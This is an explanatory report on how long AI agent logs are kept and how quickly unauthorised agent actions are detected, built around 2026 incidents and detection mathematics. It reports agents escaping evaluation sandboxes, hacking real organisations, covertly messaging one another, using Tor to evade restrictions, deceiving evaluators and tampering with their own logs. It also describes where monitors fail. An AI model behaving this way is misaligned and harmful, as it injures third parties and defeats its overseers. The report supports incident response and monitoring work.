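# How long to keep the logs of AI agents, and how quickly unauthorised actions are detected

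## What records do AI agents leave, and what do retention period and detection latency measure?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions in a computer system, often many in sequence, without a person approving each one. Agents write and test software, maintain servers and search company files. This work requires them to run commands, send requests over networks and log in with account credentials. These actions are recorded in logs, the dated records that software keeps as it runs. When an agent takes an unauthorised action (one its operator did not permit), the logs are the main evidence of what happened. The cause may be the model's own choice, a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, and it is often impossible to tell which without the logs.

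Two lengths of time determine whether logs still exist when someone needs them. The retention period is the time between writing a record and deleting it. Detection latency is the time between the first unauthorised action and the responsible organisation recognising it. An organisation cannot reconstruct an intrusion if it deletes the relevant records before it notices the intrusion.

### The records of one action

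*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes most agent systems as having three parts: a language model, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that passes prompts and results between them. The framework and the loop together form the harness, the software around the model.

A programmer might ask an agent to repair a program that no longer compiles. The harness sends the request to the model. The model writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then requests a tool call, which is a single action such as running a command or opening a file. In this example, the command downloads a missing component. The harness adds the reasoning and the tool call request to the transcript, the full record of the run, and passes the command to the operating system, which starts a new process that connects to a server. If the component is in the company's own cloud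 storage, the process presents a credential and the storage service records which account requested which file. The harness adds the output to the transcript and sends it to the model, which requests its next action.

That one command can leave entries in five places.

| Record | Where it comes from | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, with chain of thought | The harness | Instructions, the model's written reasons, each request and its result | Whatever a command sets off out of the harness's reach |
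| Tool-call log | The harness, or a small program attached to it | Time, user, machine, and the command or file in each call | The reasons, and the steps inside any script that a command starts |
| Account and API audit log | Cloud services and login systems, which note requests arriving through their programming interfaces (APIs) | Which account made which request, and whether it succeeded | Whether a person or an agent was using the account |
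| Network log | Firewalls, proxies and routers | Source, destination, time and size of each connection | Usually the content, because most traffic is encrypted |
| Host log | The operating system or security software on the machine | Processes started, files opened, connections made | The task that these steps served |

Account, network and host logs are telemetry: they come from systems that work independently of the transcript.

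Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a tool-call log in practice. Elastic, a search-software company, had given hundreds of its developers a coding agent and then realised that it had no record of what the agent did. Its security team attached a 280-line script to the points where the agent's harness pauses around an action. In the first two months after the rollout, the script logged over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines. The security software already on those machines could not have kept this record, because an agent runs under the developer's account, inside processes that the developer launched, and its commands look the same as ones the developer typed. Elastic left out prompts, model responses and file contents, which made the log easier to justify to its engineers but also means that an agent steered by a malicious instruction would appear in the log only through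 its actions.

Host logs, by contrast, record an agent's effects but not its intent. Zheng and colleagues call the separation between these two kinds of record a "semantic gap", and they built a tool to join them. The tool links an event to a reply from the agent's model by checking which process started which, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and whether file names or addresses in the reply reappear in the event. In one test, they told an agent to download and build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt, read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. The tool captured 521 events and condensed them to 37, and a second AI model given the condensed record flagged the actions as inconsistent with the stated task.

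Such matching has trouble when an agent writes a script that a scheduler runs a week later. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, report that AgentSight and similar methods fail when execution is delayed. Their system labels the processes, files and connections that descend from a given exchange with the model, so that investigators can still link them to that exchange after a delay. This matters for retention because an investigator needs the records of both an action's cause and its effect, which can be written days apart.

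Harm can also build up over several steps. An agent may be permitted to read a customer file and to send a message, but doing one after the other is a leak. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) therefore treats the ordered sequence as the unit of harm, including what the agent retrieved and which approvals it passed through. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to also log rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions.

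### Storage and retention periods

Fast-access or "hot" storage holds records that an analyst can search within seconds or minutes. Archival or "cold" storage costs less, but retrieving records from it can take minutes to days before a search can start. Grafana, which sells monitoring software, uses both tiers in its product for observing agents. It keeps recent conversations in a database built for quick queries, and compressed copies in cheaper storage until the retention period ends, which is after 30 days by default, according to its documentation.

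Recommended retention periods differ by type of record. *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and logs that serve legal compliance for one to seven years. How long a company keeps its agents' transcripts therefore depends on how it classifies them. Under this guidance, if it classifies them as debugging logs, the chain of thought is deleted within two weeks, while the audit log of the same run may be kept for years.

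Logs can also disappear before their stated retention period ends. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British and other partners, notes that many systems overwrite their oldest entries once their allotted space is full, and that default retention periods are often insufficient. Intruders also delete logs on the machines they enter, which is one reason the agencies want copies in a separate central store. Elastic's script takes a similar approach. It deletes files on the developer's machine after 30 days, and the central copy serves as the lasting record.

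### The clock of an intrusion

Six moments mark the course of an intrusion.

1. **First unauthorised action.** The agent does something outside its permission, whether or not it succeeds.
2. **First recorded trace.** An entry about the action reaches a log that someone can search. This may take seconds, or it may never happen. Elastic's deployment tools reported success on every machine while no data arrived, because the coding agent read its new settings only after a restart.
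3. **First alert.** A monitor (a rule, a classifier or an AI model that examines activity) flags the action, or an outsider reports it.
4. **Recognition.** Someone at the responsible organisation understands that an unauthorised action has taken place. An alert that an analyst dismisses as noise does not count.
5. **Containment.** The organisation stops the agent and cuts off the access it gained.
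6. **Notice.** The organisation tells those whom the intrusion harmed.

Detection latency is the time from the first moment to the fourth. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, the latency was twelve days by OpenAI's dates. OpenAI's agents escaped to the internet on 8 July, the alert came on 19 July, and recognition, first containment and notice came on 20 July. The victim's detection is timed separately. Hugging Face had already found the intrusion and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

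The security industry's closest measure to detection latency is dwell time, which Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, defines as the period an attacker spends on a system "from compromise to detection". Both the start and the end of that period are ambiguous. VERIS, a shared vocabulary for describing security incidents, defines the initial compromise as the first point at which the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an asset is harmed. If an agent probes a network for two days without authorisation before it gets in, dwell time under this definition starts only on the third day. "Detection" can mean either the moment an alert is raised or the moment someone recognises what happened, and days can pass between the two when analysts have a queue of alerts to work through.

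Published figures therefore need careful reading, and none of the three below measures how long AI agents go unnoticed. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives a global median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025. The security firm Sophos reported a median of three days for its own cases that year, according to BriefGlance's *Identity Attacks Surge as Ransomware Groups Proliferate*. IBM's 2026 survey reports 247 days, with 183 to identify the breach and 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Even without containment, IBM's figure is about thirteen times Mandiant's. Part of the gap arises because IBM reports a mean, which a few very long cases pull upwards, while Mandiant reports a median. The samples also differ. Human error and IT failure accounted for 49% of the breaches in the previous edition,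 *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), where IBM also warns that its sampling does not support statistical inference.

### Why records must outlive the delay

Let R be the retention period, L the detection latency and I the time an investigation needs. Investigators have the earliest records at hand throughout their work only if

R ≥ L + I.

In a hypothetical case, an agent tidying a firm's cloud storage finds an administrator's password in a configuration file on day 0 and uses it to create a new account. Over the next ten days, it copies customer files to an outside server through that account. No alert goes off. On day 100, an accountant questions a storage bill, an engineer finds the account, and a 40-day investigation begins. For the logs from day 0 to last until the investigation ends, the firm needs R to be at least 140 days.

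If the firm deletes its logs after 30 days, the oldest entry on day 100 dates from day 70. The investigators can see that the account exists, but not what created it or which files were copied, so the firm has to assume that every customer is affected and warn them all. If the firm deletes its logs after 180 days, the entries from day 0 are still there when the investigation ends on day 140, with 40 days to spare. If it kept its audit logs for 180 days but its transcripts for only 30, it could list the copied files but would have little chance of learning whether a planted instruction had steered the agent or the model had acted without one. That matters if other agents are still running with the same model and instructions.

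If a firm suspends all deletion as soon as it recognises an unauthorised action, R only needs to exceed L. However, the firm has to know which systems hold relevant records, and early in an investigation it often does not. Retrieving records from archival storage adds to I. Useful evidence may also be older than the first unauthorised action, for instance when someone planted the malicious instruction weeks earlier.

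Some intrusions by humans have gone undetected for longer than logs are usually kept. Kutscher describes intrusions with a backdoor called BRICKSTORM that lasted nearly 400 days, against a standard log retention of 90 days, which left victims unable to establish how the intruders first got in. The median for espionage cases was 122 days, so in at least half of them a 90-day log would have lost the earliest records of the intrusion before anyone noticed it. The Australian Signals Directorate asks organisations to consider that discovery can take up to 18 months. A typical dwell time of two weeks is a poor guide to retention, because the slowest cases to be detected are the ones that outlast the logs. Such cases may also be getting more common. BriefGlance reports that missing logs due to retention problems doubled within a year in Sophos's investigations.

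### What agents change

Agents act faster than people and can work without breaks. Fortune (2026) counts 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 9 to 13 July. That is an average of two or three a minute, so each further day of detection latency allowed several thousand more actions. Most of the actions failed, but failures also leave log entries, such as refused logins and error messages. An intruder that tries many things therefore gives a monitor more to detect than a careful human would.

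Agents also work in parallel. An explainer website, *The Hugging Face Incident*, has data on 1,206 OpenAI agents with some involvement, and about 700 of their transcripts contain evidence of taking part in the attack. One transcript may make little sense alone, and if others are missing, the investigator's sequence of events is incomplete. Hugging Face describes the attack as coming from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (temporary isolated machines). A host log kept only inside a sandbox is lost when the sandbox shuts down, whatever the retention policy.

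Elastic's figures come to roughly 200 events per machine per day from ordinary coding work, and the cost of storing them gives a company a reason to shorten R. But AI models can shorten I by reading the logs. Hugging Face used them to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

An AI agent's chain of thought can show its motive, which investigators of a human intrusion have to infer from commands. After the July incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning in millions of past runs for similar behaviour and found the models "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the evaluator. Such a search can cover only runs whose transcripts still exist. Transcripts are also not fully reliable, because a model need not write down everything that bears on its actions, and OpenAI's models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their message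 logs. The agent's operator holds the transcripts, but the damage may be elsewhere. Hugging Face had no transcripts from OpenAI when it began its investigation. According to a passage reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it retrieved some of the agent's logs from an outside machine that the agent had used as a base. It based its reconstruction on those logs. A victim that can't recover such logs has only its own telemetry to work from.

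## How long did it take to notice the agent intrusions of 2026?

In the agent intrusions of 2026 whose dates are public, the organisation running the agents took three days to notice in the fastest case and at least six months in the slowest. The intrusions happened while AI companies and their testers were training or evaluating models, mostly on exercises in which an agent has to hack into a practice target. For those exercises, they had left off some of the safeguards used in their commercial products. Companies that use agents for ordinary work may therefore be faster or slower to notice an intrusion.

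### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The twelve-day latency for the Hugging Face intrusion is measured from 8 July, but OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet by then. The event table in OpenAI's technical report puts their first unintended access at 18:24 UTC on 26 May. The agents were meant to be isolated, but they got out through a package server, an internal service that supplied them with software components. The alert that exposed them came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, 54 days after that first access.

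Even 26 May is a late starting point, because an agent had tried to reach the internet through the same server on 8 May. That attempt failed, but it was still an unauthorised action, and the alert came 72 days after it.

Staff saw signs of trouble three times before 19 July. The first was in late May, around the date of the first internet access, when an internal team noticed an agent reading or posting on a "message board", a set of notes that agents had begun leaving for one another on the package server. The team also noticed cases of disallowed internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the security incident in July did not know about the message board or what it meant that agents were communicating.

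On the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the package server. The second sign came the next day, when a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find out which machines answer. Responders traced the sweep to agents taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can exploit software flaws. They also worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

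The third sign was an outage late on 4 July, when heavy agent activity brought down the package server. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that someone had administrator control, and they opened a security incident. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used and brought up a rebuilt server early on 6 July. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

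The 54 days from first internet access to the decisive alert therefore fall into four periods:

- **26 May to 27 June (32 days).** No monitoring tool raised an alert, although a team had seen the behaviour.
- **27 June to 5 July (8 days).** Responders had an alert, had traced it to the agents and had let the evaluation run on.
- **5 to 8 July (3 days).** The server was offline or newly rebuilt, and the agents had no internet access.
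- **8 to 19 July (11 days).** The agents had internet access again, and no alert revealed it.

OpenAI had no alert to act on for 43 of the 54 days. Better monitoring could have shortened that time, but not the eight days after 27 June, because the monitoring had already flagged the activity about a day after the agents took control of the server. The responders' diagnosis was largely correct, but they misjudged how serious the activity was. They also knew about the message board, but that information had not reached the leaders in charge of the next incident eight days later.

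This makes it hard to give a single figure for OpenAI's detection latency. The latency was close to zero if detection means that someone in the company saw an agent do something forbidden. It was 32 days if detection means that responders traced the port sweep, and 40 days if it means that they opened a security incident. OpenAI did not understand that its agents had broken into another company until 20 July, after 55 days. This last figure is the most relevant to Hugging Face, because nobody could warn it before then.

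There were also traces between the rebuild and the alert. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, about twelve hours after the rebuild, and OpenAI's network controls refused another attempt on 9 July. Refusals like these are normally among the easier things to search for in a log, but OpenAI mentions no alert connected to them.

The tool raised the alert of 19 July because it detected unusual requests involving account permissions on OpenAI's own systems, which the agents were attacking separately, not because of the attack on Hugging Face. That attack had been over for almost six days, as the last action that Hugging Face could reconstruct took place at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the passage on Schneier on Security. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's systems, OpenAI would have had to learn of the Hugging Face intrusion some other way.

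Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion sooner. Agents first extracted data from one of its production machines at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so detection took roughly two to five days. That was still too slow to prevent most of the damage. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

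On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again because its own investigation had found Hugging Face credentials that needed revoking. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes what followed, based on a conference talk by OpenAI. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials because the intruder had used them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of OpenAI's package server. Each company held records that could identify the agents, but they made the connection only when they compared those records.

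Responders began to shut down the evaluation at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert, and completed the first round of containment the next day. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The page would have gone out by 10 July, about two days after the agents regained internet access instead of eleven. But OpenAI had already improved these monitors using what it learned from the incident, an advantage no monitor would have had in July. The estimate also doesn't account for how people would have responded to the page, and on 27 June the people who received an alert let the evaluation continue.

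Almost everything known about the missed signs comes from OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that their work covered 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. The observation in late May, the port sweep and the outage all fall outside that period. OpenAI's concessions differ slightly between its two accounts, which were published on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post that they "should have".

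Who saw which alert now matters legally. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Records of how staff handled an alert can therefore matter as much as the logs that triggered it.

### Anthropic

OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. In response, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own hacking evaluations on 23 July. That day it found runs in which its model Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all such evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. It told the organisations, or tried to, on 27 July and published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026),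 on 30 July.

Irregular, an outside testing firm, provided the evaluations. Claude was told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The earliest incidents date to April. Anthropic does not give the day, so these took between 85 and 114 days to notice.

Finding the incidents took only one of those days. Nothing monitored these runs as they happened, and there were no alerts, so the evidence stayed in the transcripts until Anthropic had a reason to look. Anthropic judged that real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs or a more thorough review of transcripts could have exposed the problem sooner. The date of discovery therefore depended largely on when the Hugging Face intrusion came to light. Had that happened in October, the incidents from April might have stayed unnoticed for six months.

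The runs had also ended by the time they were detected, so there was nothing left to contain. Anthropic reports in a later assessment that each run lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. Even the shortest possible latency, 85 days, is 60 times as long as the longest run. A monitor that took a day to process a transcript could still have interrupted some of these attacks, but a search three months later could only establish what had happened.

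The affected organisations did no better. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three, and neither had detected anything. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. One of the other two organisations was a security company.

Claude reached the security company's systems through a malicious package it uploaded to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The registry's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, much faster than anything else in this section, but 15 systems had already downloaded and run it. The removal did not affect the credentials that Claude had already collected from one of those systems and used to get further into the security company's infrastructure. Anthropic, the only organisation that could have stopped the agent, learned of the episode on 24 July.

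A fourth incident, from January 2026, took longer to find. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search missed a set of transcripts from evaluations that also had internet access, and Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR. Detection therefore took between 182 and 242 days. Anthropic then scanned a far larger collection of transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

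Anthropic could make these discoveries only because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 90 days, the record of the January incident would have been gone by 1 May at the latest. On 24 July, the oldest surviving transcript would have been from 25 April, so most of April's transcripts would have been missing too. The victims had noticed nothing, so quite possibly nobody would ever have learned of these intrusions.

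### The UK AI Security Institute, Google, Meta and the public wikis

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was the quickest to notice. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in one of its hacking evaluations took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI notified GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity had taken place, and then published its account on 4 August.

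AISI thus needed about three days to get an alert, then at most an hour to understand and contain the problem. OpenAI took five and a half hours on 19 July just to begin stopping runs. AISI was somewhat lucky, though. It points out that the alert came from general monitoring and that nothing was monitoring the evaluation itself. The agent had turned to Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, and an agent that stayed on ordinary connections might have continued for longer. While the agent was still running, someone outside AISI publicly challenged the malicious code that the agent had proposed for an open-source project, and a maintainer refused to accept it.

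Google's case resembles Anthropic's. Its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, during an evaluation run by Irregular. Google learned of this at the end of July, two to three months later, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The public heard of it seven weeks after that, on 18 September. Google had decided that the incidents did not need disclosing because the model had done no harm and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

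For Meta's case and a further OpenAI case, the only date available is that of disclosure. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, as Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports. OpenAI disclosed on 4 August that a model had broken into a real website that shared its name with the fictional target of an exercise, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Both intrusions happened during evaluations by Irregular. Agents from four developers had therefore reached real systems from one firm's tests, and no developer said so publicly before 30 July.

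Outsiders found the remaining cases. The programmer Willison (2026) indexes such incidents on his weblog. He records that in September four independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, reported that OpenAI agents on a web-research task had used public wikis to exchange thousands of messages. The first test edits dated from 11 May. About a week after that report, three of the four researchers reported that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a registry for software written in Ruby, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found edits by OpenAI agents from 12 May onwards. Willison noted its findings on 7 October, 148 days after the first of those edits.

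These last figures measure how long it took for an incident to become public. OpenAI may have known earlier, so they are upper limits on how long it took to detect the incidents. The owners of the wikis probably did go that long without noticing, because an edit to a practice page looks like any other. Wikimedia found the activity once it knew what to search for.

### The intervals side by side

The table gives the dates of the moments of the clock for each case. "Operator" means the organisation that ran the agents or commissioned the test. The table has no column for the first recorded trace because transcripts record actions as they happen. A dash marks a missing date.

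| Case | First unauthorised action | First alert or outside report | Operator's recognition | Agents stopped | Affected parties told | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from first internet access | 26 May | 27 June (staff had seen signs in late May) | 20 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 55 days (54 to the decisive alert) |
| OpenAI, from regained access | 8 July | 19 July | 20 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 12 days (11 to the alert) |
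| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | None | 24 July | Runs already over | From 27 July | 85–114 days |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | None | August | Run already over | By September | 182–242 days |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 28 July | Within an hour of the alert | By 4 August for GitHub | 3 days |
| Google | May | – | End of July | Model ended each intrusion | – | About 61–91 days |
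| Meta | – | – | By 5 August | – | – | Unknown |
| OpenAI, test by Irregular | – | – | By 4 August | – | – | Unknown |
| OpenAI, public wikis | 11 May | September | – | – | – | About 4 months to the public report |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | May | September | – | – | – | About 4 months to the public report |
| OpenAI, Wikimedia sites | 12 May | By 7 October | – | – | – | At most 148 days to the public report |

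Five of these cases have a usable figure for how long the operator took to notice: AISI, OpenAI with Hugging Face, Google, and Anthropic's two. The median is Google's two to three months, whether OpenAI's time is counted as 12 days or 55. Five cases are too few for a reliable average, but they show that AISI's three days were unusually short.

The rows are also less independent than they look. Google's case and both of Anthropic's arose in evaluations by the same firm, and the discoveries cluster in the days after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. For Anthropic, and perhaps for Google, the latency is roughly the time between the intrusion and that date. It shows how long these companies went without looking, but is weak evidence of how long an intrusion would go unnoticed under regular review.

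### How this compares with ordinary intrusions

The best-known measure of detection time is the median dwell time in Mandiant's annual M-Trends report, which Kutscher reports rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Google's figure in the table is four to six times as long as the 2025 median. However, delays that long used to be normal for intrusions by humans. Mandiant's median for 2015 was 146 days, according to the security-news page Fixed Intel.

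Mandiant measures how long it takes for someone to detect an intruder in the victim's systems, while the table shows how long the agents' operator took, so the two are not quite comparable. An ordinary intruder has no operator who would want to detect the intrusion. The fair comparison is with the agents' victims, whose results vary widely. Hugging Face took two to five days, less than Mandiant's median of nine days for intrusions that victims detected themselves. The organisations that Claude broke into had not detected anything when Anthropic called, in at least one case three months or more after the event.

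Like the victims of the agent intrusions, many other organisations learn of an intrusion from someone else. In Mandiant's investigations for 2025, victims were the first to find evidence of the intrusion in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before, and an outside party told them in 34%. The median dwell time in those outside-notified cases was 25 days, nearly three times as long as when victims found the intruder themselves. When the intruder is an agent under test, its operator could also raise the alarm. In principle this should help, because the operator has the transcripts and can see the whole attack. In 2026, Anthropic told the victims of its agents about intrusions that they would probably have missed, but no operator warned a victim while an attack was still going on.

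The long delays also had different causes. Mandiant attributes the rise in its median largely to intruders who settle in network equipment such as routers, where security teams often collect no telemetry. North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false identities, and espionage groups both work hard to stay hidden, and both had a median of 122 days. Most of the agents did not try hard to hide, since Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents and OpenAI's agents were active enough to crash a server. The agent intrusions were more like those in network equipment, where telemetry is also often missing. OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but it did not run those monitors on the evaluations in which the intrusion began.

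This suggests that operators could cut these delays considerably by extending monitoring they already have. Extending it may help less with agents that try to hide. In one small example, AISI's agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone questioned its code in public, and it considered continuing under a new identity.

### Cases missing from the table

A list of known incidents can include only those that someone has discovered and made public. This tends to make detection look faster than it is, because the slowest cases have not been discovered yet.

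A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that two intrusions begin on the first day of every month from January to November 2026, and that one of each pair takes 10 days to discover and the other 300. The true average is 155 days. By 5 December, all eleven quick cases have been discovered, but only the two slow ones that began in January and February. The average for these thirteen known cases is 55 days, about a third of the true figure.

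The 2026 cases fit this pattern, because in each one further searching turned up older events and lengthened the known delay. The Decoder's early report, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, gave the gap between the agents' first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation as "at least a week". In a conference talk in early August, OpenAI dated the first internet access to 26 May. Anthropic's earliest known incident moved from April to January after it searched the transcripts it had missed the first time. The reports on the wikis and RubyGems then added activity from May that had gone unreported all summer.

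The table could also overstate the typical time to detection, because cases that are caught quickly may never be published. An agent that a monitor stops within minutes seldom makes the news, and a company may keep quiet about an intrusion it considers harmless, as Google did until a newspaper asked. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many such cases there are. Even a large number would not shorten the delays in the serious cases, which determine how long an investigator will need the logs.

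Anthropic has searched most extensively for older cases, and its wider scan is some evidence that few other intrusions as severe as the known four remain undetected in its records. AISI is also auditing its past evaluations. Both can do this because they kept transcripts and have staff who know what to look for. A company that uses agents for everyday work and deletes their transcripts after a few weeks has no comparable way to check, so its undetected cases would be the least likely to appear in a list of known intrusions.

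## What determines the delay, and can it be calculated?

Detection latency is the sum of four stretches of time. An entry about the unauthorised action has to arrive somewhere searchable, a review has to start, the monitor has to see enough to raise an alert, and a person has to work out what the alert means:

latency = arrival + wait for review + evidence + triage.

An organisation can calculate the arrival time and the wait for review from its own settings and schedules, and it can estimate triage time from the number of alerts its staff handle. The time needed to gather evidence has a mathematical lower limit, but that limit depends on how differently an agent behaves once it goes wrong, which is hard to know before the first case.

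In the 2026 cases, triage was rarely the longest part of the delay. Anthropic recognised what its agents had done only about a day after it began its search, and OpenAI about a day after its decisive alert.

### Waiting for the record

Log entries from the agent's own software can arrive within seconds. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exports its logs every 5 seconds and its usage metrics every 60 seconds by default, according to Anthropic's *monitoring usage* guide. Account records tend to be slower. CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon's cloud, delivers entries about five minutes after a request on average, though AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* says this time is not guaranteed. A monitor that compares what an agent said it would do with what its account did has to wait for the slower log.

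Average delays also obscure log entries that arrive very late or never. If someone misconfigures the storage that CloudTrail writes to, the service retries delivery for 30 days, so a record can arrive a month late. Claude Code has no such fallback by default. Anthropic warns that when Claude Code cannot reach the server that collects its telemetry, it keeps working and drops the data without showing an error in the application. Monitors that rely on this telemetry cannot detect the actions it would have recorded.

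A record can also end up where nobody connects it with related records. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* covers more than 750 intrusions, of which 87% touched several kinds of system, such as office machines, cloud services and login accounts. In many of the intrusions, the evidence was in the logs, but defenders had to piece it together from disconnected sources while the attack was under way.

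### Waiting for the review

If a monitor reads each transcript 30 minutes after the run ends, the review of a violation v hours into a T-hour run starts T − v + 0.5 hours after the violation. For a 20-minute run, that delay is less than an hour. The longest of Anthropic's incident runs lasted about 34 hours, so the review would have started more than 34 hours after a violation in the opening minutes. If violations are equally likely at any point in such a run, the average delay is about 17.5 hours. Anthropic counts hours of active work, so the elapsed time may have been longer.

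This wait depends on when the monitor is scheduled to run, not on how fast it works. A monitor that reads the unfinished transcript once an hour starts at most an hour after the violation, however long the run lasts. A weekly scan starts up to seven days after the violation, and three and a half days after it on average.

Some violations escape review altogether, because a firm that cannot afford to read everything may read only a random share of its runs. Call that share s, and let r be the monitor's recall, the share of real violations it flags. A review catches any one offending run with probability s × r, so all n offending runs escape with probability

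(1 − sr)ⁿ.

Anthropic's four incidents comprised seven runs. A hypothetical firm with seven such runs that reviews 5% of its transcripts with 80% recall has a 4% chance of catching each run and about a 75% chance (0.96⁷) of missing all seven. It would have to review 44% of its transcripts to reduce the chance of missing all seven to 5%.

The delay can be calculated from the same numbers. If each offending run has a 4% chance of being caught, the first catch comes on average at the 25th such run. If one happens every week, the firm finds out after about half a year on average.

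The formula assumes that the firm picks each run independently and that the monitor's misses are unrelated. Both assumptions are doubtful here. Four of Anthropic's seven runs were repeats of one evaluation and attacked the same target, so a monitor that missed one of them would probably have missed the others. Anthropic also found that its new after-the-fact monitors of the chain of thought would have missed the run in which Claude uploaded a malicious package, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The same reasoning would probably cause a miss every time it appeared.

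Correlation between misses matters more when a larger share of transcripts is reviewed. In the extreme case, a monitor has an 80% chance of being able to recognise a given kind of violation. If it can, it catches every instance it reads, and otherwise it catches none. With 5% of transcripts reviewed, all seven runs escape detection with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95⁷, or 76%, almost the same as before. With every transcript reviewed, the independent formula gives a chance of about 1 in 78,000 that all seven escape, while the correlated one gives 20%. A firm that reads very little should therefore read more, while a firm that already reads everything gains more from a second monitor that works differently.

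Choosing runs in batches harms detection more when the share reviewed is low. If the firm reviews 5% of its evaluations in full, and all seven offending runs belong to one evaluation, the review misses all seven about 95% of the time. A filter can do much better than random choice. In its wider search, Anthropic first scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and then had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The chance of catching a violation is then the filter's recall multiplied by Claude's, even though Claude reads only about 2% of the transcripts. However, the filter's recall is close to zero for violations that don't involve internet access.

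### Gathering enough evidence

A single action is often ambiguous. For example, a refused connection may come from a mistyped address or from the start of a network scan. A monitor that alerts on every refusal overwhelms its analysts with alerts, but waiting for more refusals delays detection. Statisticians study this trade-off as quickest change detection. A stream of observations changes from one pattern to another at an unknown moment, and the aim is to detect the change as soon as possible while keeping false alarms rare.

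The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain it as follows. For each observation, here an action, the monitor compares two probabilities: f₁, the probability of seeing it from an agent that has gone wrong, and f₀, the probability of seeing it from an agent working normally. It takes the logarithm of their ratio, ℓ = ln(f₁/f₀), and adds it to a running score:

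Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ), with W₀ = 0.

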